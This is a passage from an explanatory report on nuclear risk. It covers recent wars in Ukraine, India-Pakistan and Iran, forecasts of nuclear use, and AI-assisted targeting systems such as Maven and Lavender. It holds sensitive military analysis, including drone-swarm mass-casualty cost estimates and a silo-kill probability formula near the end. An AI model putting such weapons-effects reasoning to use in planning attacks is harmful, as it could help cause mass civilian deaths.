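The small risks add up, however. If Arvia and Belmark fight ten such wars, the chance that at least one goes nuclear is nearly 10 per cent. If secure arsenals make wars common enough, they can increase the overall danger even though they make each war less dangerous.

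India and Pakistan are the usual example of the paradox. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later they were fighting over heights that Pakistani troops had seized near Kargil, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. But *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) argued that Pakistan takes such risks because escalation is a real danger, not because it is unlikely. In Kapur's view, that danger restrains India, whose stronger army could otherwise punish Pakistan at will, and quickly brings in outside powers to mediate.

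Statistical studies disagree about Snyder's paradox. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states had fewer wars and more low-level clashes, much as the paradox predicts. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found neither effect. There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states, and so few wars between them, that how researchers treat a single case such as Kargil can change the result. Leaders may feel the temptation the paradox describes, but the historical record is too thin to show how often they act on it.

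### Three powers instead of two

During the Cold War, American planners measured their forces against the Soviet Union and assumed that whatever deterred Moscow would also deter Beijing. China's growth has weakened that assumption. In 2023, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress concluded that the United States must be ready to deter Russia and China at the same time.

Peters argues that any two of three equal powers could together gain the ability to disarm the third, even if neither could do so alone. The missile example supports this. Arvia's 400 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying one of Belmark's, would leave Belmark with 200. If a third state, Castria, joined the attack with 400 missiles of its own, the two attackers could fire 800 and cut Belmark to 100, the minimum it thinks it needs. With slightly more accurate missiles, they could leave Belmark with fewer than that.

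Belmark could respond by expanding its arsenal to 800 missiles, to equal its two rivals combined. But 800 missiles would also be enough to disarm either rival, so both would have good reason to build more as well. If all three kept trying to match the other two combined, each arsenal would double in every round, from 400 to 800 to 1,600 and so on. They could never all succeed, because if a, b and c are the sizes of the three arsenals, a = b + c and b = a + c can both be true only if c is zero.

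The reply to Peters is that deterrence depends on how many weapons survive an attack, not on whether the totals are equal. Suppose Belmark keeps its 400 missiles but puts half of them on submarines that its rivals cannot find. Arvia and Castria can now aim all 800 of their missiles at the 200 left on land, four to each, and destroy all but about a dozen. Belmark would still have about 212 missiles, more than twice as many as if it had kept all 400 on land. This argument depends on the submarines staying hidden.

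Deterring two rivals may still take more weapons than deterring one. After a war with Arvia, Belmark would need enough weapons left to deter Castria, so it might want 200 surviving weapons where 100 used to be enough. This is a better argument for a larger force than the fear of a joint surprise attack. Two governments planning such an attack would have to trust each other to keep it secret, and each would have to empty its silos while its partner might still have missiles in reserve.

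Peters agrees that a secure second-strike capability ultimately keeps three powers stable, but he thinks the United States will probably need missile defences to have one. Such defences raise the worry behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is that they make a first strike more attractive. Peters replies that the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union successfully in the first 15 years of the Cold War and chose not to. This is a fair point, but it also weakens his own warning, because it suggests that states do not attack merely because they can. He concedes that a three-power world may need political measures as well as weapons to be stable.

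### Ukraine: threats, doctrine and tear gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned outsiders not to interfere and within days ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. American officials saw no change in how the weapons were deployed. The more serious scare came that autumn, when Russia was losing ground. Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said he would defend Russian territory with every means available and was not bluffing. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk of Russia using a short-range nuclear weapon. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence at one point put the chance as high as 50 per cent if Ukraine trapped the roughly 30,000 Russian troops around Kherson.

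The United States privately warned Russia, and China's leader publicly opposed nuclear threats. In November 2022 the Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river without being trapped, so the estimate of 50 per cent was never tested. Putin may have decided against using nuclear weapons whatever happened at Kherson, or the retreat may have meant that he never had to choose.

In November 2024 Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the Russian state. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which describes Ukraine and its Western allies. It also lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border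 among the conditions for nuclear use.

On the day Putin signed the doctrine, Ukraine fired American-supplied missiles into Russia. Ukrainian troops already held part of Russia's Kursk region. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers, although the doctrine, like the one before it, lists attacks that could disrupt Russia's nuclear response among the grounds for nuclear use. Russia answered all of this with conventional weapons. The doctrine permits Putin to use nuclear weapons but does not commit him to using them, so it is a poor guide to what would provoke him. Wan thinks the bomber attack could have ended much worse if Russia had taken it for a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

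The threats still had some effect. NATO governments kept their own troops out of the war and hesitated for months before sending tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft. They eventually sent all three, and each delivery made the next threat slightly less believable. This is dangerous too, because a leader whose warnings no longer work may look for a more forceful way to give them. Russia is not the only state relying more on its nuclear arsenal. SIPRI reports that several nuclear-armed states have widened the role of these weapons and lowered the threshold for using them.

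Relatively mild chemical agents have been used in the war in Ukraine. SIPRI reports that visits in 2025 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed a riot control agent, the kind of irritant found in tear gas, at battlefield sites there. The convention allows police to use such agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. Drones can drop them into a trench to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them.

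The findings establish that the agent was present but not who used it, and several states have formally asked Russia to explain. The United States, and later the Dutch and German intelligence services, also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. All of this falls far short of a nerve gas attack, but it suggests that it is hard to keep less deadly agents off a battlefield when one of the warring states is a great power, even with a treaty that has inspectors and 193 parties.

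### India and Pakistan: four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft in the air battle that followed. India later admitted losses without saying how many. For the next two days, both sides sent drones and shells across the border. Early on 10 May, India struck several Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan fired at bases in India.

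The fighting stopped that afternoon, after senior Indian and Pakistani army officers agreed by telephone to a ceasefire. Trump announced it before either government did. American officials had been calling both capitals, and Pakistan thanked the United States for arranging the ceasefire, but India insists that the two sides agreed to it themselves. Nobody has shown whether the American calls, the losses or the fear of escalation did most to end the fighting.

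India's choice of targets worried nuclear specialists. One of the air bases, Nur Khan, is in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On 10 May news agencies reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. The prime minister may have called it to send a signal to Washington as much as to Delhi.

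Another base, at Sargodha, lies near the Kirana Hills, where analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons in tunnels. Rumours spread online that India had hit the tunnels and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied attacking the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. Damien Symon, a satellite-image analyst, later reported what he believed was an impact mark on a hillside there. The strikes on the air bases are well established, but even if he is right, a mark on the surface is not evidence that India attacked a weapons store.

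The rumours were themselves dangerous, because a Pakistani general who believed that India was bombing the nuclear tunnels would have had a reason to use the weapons before losing them. Wan notes that AI-generated material spread widely during the conflict and cites researchers who think such disinformation pushes governments towards more belligerent positions.

India and Pakistan probably gained some protection from keeping most of their warheads in storage. SIPRI counts 12 of India's warheads as deployed and none of Pakistan's. Taking warheads out of storage and fitting them to missiles would take time, which leaders could use to talk. But satellites might detect the warheads being moved, and the other side could mistake a precaution for preparations to attack.

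The longer record is less reassuring, because India has struck harder in each crisis. In 2016 it answered an attack in Kashmir with a short ground raid, and in 2019 with an air strike on a single site. In 2025 it hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. Both governments then told their publics that they had won, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would no longer give in to "nuclear blackmail". If both sides now believe they can fight at this level without a nuclear war, the next crisis may start close to the level of fighting at which this one stopped. This is close to what Snyder's paradox predicts, although Pakistan's apparent signalling on 10 May fits Kapur's view better.

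### Iran: bombed plants and missing uranium

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the wars of 2025 and 2026 mainly affect whether a new state will acquire them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked Iran. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

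The strikes wrecked most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that nearly 22,000 enrichment centrifuges were out of action. Iranian officials later said that enrichment had stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

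According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, only about seven are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Reaching 60 per cent means removing roughly 988 of the other atoms, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing only about four more. The stock contains some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, hence the common estimate of ten bombs. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi cautioned that this does not mean Iran has a weapon. It would still have to finish the enrichment, turn the material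 into metal and build a working device.

No inspector has checked this stock since the first attack, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the stock was intact. Diplomats thought much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. That month the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked to look inside, but Iran refused.

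The new enrichment plant may be in the same tunnel complex. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that Iran had meant to put it there, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe so too. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. The plant could be an empty hall, but if it has even a few hundred working centrifuges, it could enrich enough of the stock for a bomb fairly quickly.

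Inspections nearly resumed more than once. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to restart them, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information. In February 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, attended two rounds of American-Iranian talks in Geneva. Two days after the second round, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. During the war a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power plant was damaged. A strike on a running reactor could spread radioactive material even if no one used a nuclear weapon.

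Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June in which Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Both sides agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil, with the IAEA watching. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after they announced the deal. By November the two governments were quietly talking again. In *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, Salem (2026) took Trump's remarks as his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might prevent another major round of fighting.

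In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks explain why Iran shut the inspectors out, but they cannot explain the non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025, which came a day before the bombing began and concerned failures going back to 2019.

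Great-power rivalry has also weakened the referral. After a similar referral in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto any action that follows, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out.

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a step that only North Korea has ever announced. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, reports that a member of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill on 28 March, a month into the war. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, could veto it. In mid-November, members of parliament were still debating withdrawal, along with a possible change of nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible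 shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

Iran may gain more from threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than from leaving it. A departing member must give three months' notice, and Israel and the United States could use those months to attack. Analysts interviewed in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) add that Iran already keeps inspectors out while remaining a member, which leaves its intentions unclear. Formal withdrawal would look like a decision to build a bomb, and Iran could lose Russia's help with its civilian reactors.

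Whether the 2025 attacks made an Iranian bomb less likely is disputed. Their defenders can say that Iran has lost most of its known centrifuges and that nobody has produced evidence of a weapon. SIPRI argues that the attacks undermined non-proliferation by ending continuous monitoring, and that they showed how exposed a state without nuclear weapons is to states that have them. The strikes damaged the plants and delayed any bomb, but they also gave Iran a new motive to build one and ended the inspections that could have shown how long the delay will be.

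### Restraint or luck?

These wars can be read as evidence that nuclear restraint is robust. Putin accepted a humiliating retreat, the occupation of Russian territory and an attack on his bombers without using a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days. Israel and the United States relied on conventional bombs even against deeply buried plants. Leaders seem to understand that nuclear use would lose them allies and invite retaliation, and none of them wants to be the first to use a nuclear weapon after eight decades.

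Alternatively, the worst moments may have passed for reasons nobody fully controlled. The Russian troops got out of Kherson, no Indian missile hit a nuclear store in Pakistan, and no stray missile arrived at the wrong moment. Three wars without nuclear use are also limited evidence that the risk is low. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 73 per cent chance of none in all three.

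Historians may take decades to establish what happened in these crises. In October 1962, American leaders considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they learned only 30 years later. The records that would show how close Putin came to using nuclear weapons in 2022, or what Pakistan's leaders discussed on 10 May 2025, are still secret. On present evidence, leaders did show restraint, but some of the conditions that made it easier were accidental, and it would be rash to count on them again.

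### How likely is nuclear use?

Several groups have tried to estimate the risk that these weapons are used. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was 29 per cent. No attack came, but that does not prove them wrong, because an event with a 29 per cent chance usually does not happen.

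The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* polled 357 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2024, and 48 per cent expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within a decade. That figure is the share of respondents who chose that answer, presumably because they thought nuclear use more likely than not. It is not an estimate of the probability of nuclear use, since it would be the same whether those respondents were barely persuaded or certain.

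The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the specialists and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. The specialists know more about nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters have better forecasting records. But those records come mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two, and neither group has been able to learn from past mistakes in forecasting nuclear war.

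It is impossible to tell from history which group is closer to the truth. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of going 81 years without nuclear use. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 92 per cent. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is therefore consistent with either figure, although one is ten times the other. The risk has also varied over time, since a year with a war like Ukraine's is surely more dangerous than a quiet one.

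Polls like these also tend to attract people who work on nuclear risk, and their answers can change with the week's news. The polls are more useful for comparisons, such as which war the same respondents consider most dangerous, than for the figures themselves.

The Doomsday Clock reflects the collective judgement of a board convened by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The board sets the clock once a year, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Its judgement covers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear risk, and no formula converts the setting into a probability of war. During the Cuban missile crisis, probably the most dangerous two weeks of the nuclear age, the clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight.

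## What has AI-assisted targeting changed in recent wars?

In the war with Iran, American officers chose and struck targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone footage that nobody had time to watch. People approve Maven's targets and order the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Besides the danger to nuclear forces, AI-assisted targeting raises the question of whether very large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb.

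### One target's path through Maven

If a truck carrying a ballistic missile drives out of a tunnel in southern Iran, a satellite may photograph it, a drone may film it and a receiver may pick up its crew's radio signals. The Maven Smart System puts all of this on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

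Computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around a truck and labels it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label, a check the software has needed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the Pentagon's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It has probably improved since then.

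The truck now joins a list of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers can sort the list by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank it by strategic importance. Maven also proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit the truck and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and orders the attack from the same screen. Drones or satellites film the result, and the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, which can include the truck again if it survived.

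Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary English, and it can summarise documents, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official at the agency that handles American satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures but gives no measurements to support them. The Pentagon has told its suppliers to remove Claude because Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

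People still confirm the labels, approve the targets and give the orders. It is unclear how carefully they did so in Iran, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that automation bias could turn approval into a formality.

### How fast, and how much of it was AI?

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These are the attacker's own figures. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, says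 Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that it displayed one somebody had chosen years earlier.

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. But nobody in an exercise is really trying to hide, and the comparison covers only output, so it doesn't show whether 20 people would notice as many mistakes as 2,000.

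Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the war with earlier ones, using numbers the armed forces announced. Airwars is a London group that tracks civilian harm.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets announced | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first four days, 2026 | United States and Israel | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 | About 480 |
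| Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | Israel | 900 | 75 |
| Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | United States | More than 1,000 | About 20 |
| Islamic State, first six months, from 2014 | US-led coalition | Just over 3,000 | About 17 |

The comparison is rough because armed forces publish different counts, and one target may take several strikes and a strike may use several bombs. Airwars also had to estimate Israel's share of the 2026 total, partly by assuming that Israel kept up its first-day rate of 500 targets.

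The Yemen campaign is a good reason to doubt that AI alone explains the high number of strikes in Iran. The United States already had Maven in the spring of 2025, with more than 20,000 users, and it hit about 20 targets a day in Yemen. The war in Iran differed mainly in size. Two air forces attacked at once, with far more aircraft and munitions, and Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025. Iran also had many more targets. On the first day, the attackers could work through a list that Americans had compiled over decades, so they needed little help from AI to reach a very high count.

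AI should make more difference once a military runs out of targets it had prepared in advance. The Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites, reported that before October 2023 the Israeli air force ran out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. In Iran, the American campaign was still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures in Pigman (2026), *AI at war*. That pace is consistent with software finding new targets, although a large country with a large army would also have taken a while to run out of them.

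By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

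### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say at least 175 people died. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

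The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls. The military's own investigation made the preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, set the missile's coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. An American official told the AP that one analyst had recognised the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who develop targets never learned of it.

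Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, such as the missile truck, whereas the naval base was a fixed site, the kind that people list long before a war. Klare, however, writes that according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had gone onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he too calls AI's part in the strike unclear. RUSI thinks AI tools almost certainly helped with some stage of the attack, such as modelling it or matching a weapon to the target. In all these accounts, the fatal mistake was in old data that people had failed to correct.

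American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for an arms agency, and the resulting air strike killed three people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 attack that killed ten civilians.

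Software might even have saved the school. A program that compares old and new images could have detected the walls and entrances, and Albergotti points out that an internet search would also have found the school. There seem to have been warnings, too. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted officers to recheck old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

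If those sources are right, the demand for targets did more harm than any fault in the software. The more targets people must review, the less time they have for each. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts must handle 1,000 targets in a day, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each target would get 24 hours of work. The real campaign had far more than 20 people checking targets, but its planners faced the same trade-off whenever they used a gain in speed to strike more places instead of checking each one longer.

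Even a small error rate also produces many mistakes when the list is long. If one in 100 entries on a list of 13,000 is wrong, the list contains 130 mistakes. Careful reviewers who catch nine in ten would miss 13 of them, while hurried reviewers who catch half would miss 65. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He added that armed forces rarely ask for software features that protect civilians.

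Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut staff at a Pentagon office that was updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the AP that everyone knew the lists were out of date.

A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted an investigation in April, but the Pentagon had still not published it in late November. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report. AI's exact part in Minab will remain unknown until the findings come out, and it may be hard to establish even then. After American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars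 that the armed forces could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In Gaza, Israel used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to propose targets such as buildings. +972 Magazine reported that operators reviewed its suggestions very quickly before a strike. In April 2024 the magazine described another system, Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

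The Israeli military disputes this. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, that no system decides who is a militant, and that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot determine who is right without the records. The officers' account is still the most detailed evidence from any war of how minimal a human check can become. Much of what they described was policy, including commanders' decision that 20 seconds was enough for a check.

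AI has a narrower role in Ukraine, where both sides use small drones that a pilot steers by video. Jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target. Software can lock on to an object the pilot has selected and steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These drones are not fully autonomous weapons, since a person chooses the target.

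For now, AI in Ukraine helps most with hitting a target and much less with choosing one. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### Does precision make mass killing less likely?

Accurate weapons can replace very powerful ones. The distance at which an explosion wrecks a building grows with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the explosive to do the same damage. This is one reason the United States no longer keeps 25-megaton bombs, as it did in the 1960s. The largest bomb in its recent stockpile yields about 1.2 megatons. Precision can also make a nuclear weapon unnecessary, as in the American bombing of Iran's buried nuclear plants.

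However, a weapon that does less harm each time may be used more often. If a new bomb kills a fifth as many bystanders as the old one, but an air force drops ten times as many bombs, twice as many bystanders die. Airwars recorded more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month of the war in Gaza, while Israel was attacking nearly 500 targets a day. Gaza is a poor test of precision, because American intelligence reportedly judged that 40 to 45 per cent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used there by mid-December 2023 were unguided. It is better evidence that selecting targets quickly does not by itself keep deaths down.

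Precision probably makes a government less likely to destroy a city to hit a factory. It gives much less protection against a government that wants to kill many people, and could even help that government pick out its victims while sparing the buildings.

### Could a drone swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate, so that one person can direct many. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has argued that swarms of small drones, each with an explosive charge big enough to kill one person, could match the death toll at Hiroshima for less than the cost of a nuclear weapon. He assumed that each drone might cost $100 and that half the drones would succeed. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. He doubled that to $40 million to allow for delivery.

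In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke concluded that drone swarms were unlikely in the near future to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They argued that swarms capable of this were neither clearly cheaper than existing weapons nor within industry's capacity to produce. For comparison, they cited estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. They also cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

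The war in Ukraine has made the production forecast out of date. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, more than 2,000 times the number forecast for the whole world over a decade. Ukrainian officials expected to make even more in 2026. These drones are much smaller and simpler than the aircraft the forecasters had in mind, but close to the kind Aguirre described. Maas and colleagues had acknowledged that a war between well-matched states could quickly change the situation.

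Their argument about cost has held up better. Ukraine budgeted nearly $600 for each of those 4.5 million drones, about six times Aguirre's figure. At that price, his attack would cost about $240 million instead of $40 million. His estimate also assumes that half the drones kill somebody. At that rate, one year's supply would have killed more than two million people, far more than any serious estimate of the soldiers killed on both sides in the whole war. Many drones target vehicles, and soldiers protect themselves with jammers, nets and trenches. If one drone in 20 killed a person, 100,000 deaths would take two million drones and cost about $2.4 billion, including delivery. People in an undefended city would be easier to kill than soldiers, though many could survive by staying indoors.

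Getting the drones there is harder still. For its raid on Russia's bombers in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones close to the airfields in trucks, and President Zelensky said the preparations took more than 18 months. Nobody could hide 200,000 drones that way. A state at war could launch them across a nearby front line or from ships, but its enemy would probably notice the preparations. For the same reason, Maas and colleagues doubt that terrorists could attack on that scale.

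None of this settles whether a drone swarm should count as a weapon of mass destruction, since the UN's 1948 definition requires an effect like that of an atomic bomb, not a million deaths. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, believes swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Maas and colleagues quote him without disagreeing. A swarm that could do this would fit the definition, but no known swarm comes close. An American test used 103 drones, and most of Ukraine's millions of drones fly one at a time, each with its own pilot.

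The label would also be hard to apply to drones. A single nuclear warhead is a weapon of mass destruction, but a hundred small drones are an ordinary weapon, and a few hundred thousand of the same model might not be. Any threshold would be a number of drones, and a government could cross it by building more of the same model. A drone that carries nerve gas or anthrax is a clearer case, because its cargo would make even a single drone part of a weapon of mass destruction.

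## Can AI make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy?

AI can probably make truck-mounted missiles easier to find, and it may help navies follow noisy submarines. There is no public evidence that AI lets any state disarm another major nuclear power. But governments cannot be sure how well their own weapons would survive an attack, and their responses to that doubt can themselves be dangerous.

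The modern debate began with Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) in *International Security*. They argued that new technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons, and that the United States should therefore improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In reply to a later article by Lieber and Press, MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald agreed that many technologies were improving but wanted "much stronger evidence" before concluding that arms reductions had stopped making sense.

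A country can protect its nuclear missiles from attack by putting them in silos strong enough to withstand a near miss, hiding them, keeping them moving, or owning so many that some are bound to survive. Accurate warheads defeat strong silos. Sensors, and software that analyzes their data, help an attacker find missiles that are hidden or moving. Large numbers are harder to overcome, but an attacker that needs two warheads per target instead of four can hit twice as many targets.

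### Silos and accuracy

Whether a silo survives depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The median miss distance is the one that half of all warheads beat, landing closer to the target. The chance p that one warhead destroys the silo is:

p = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

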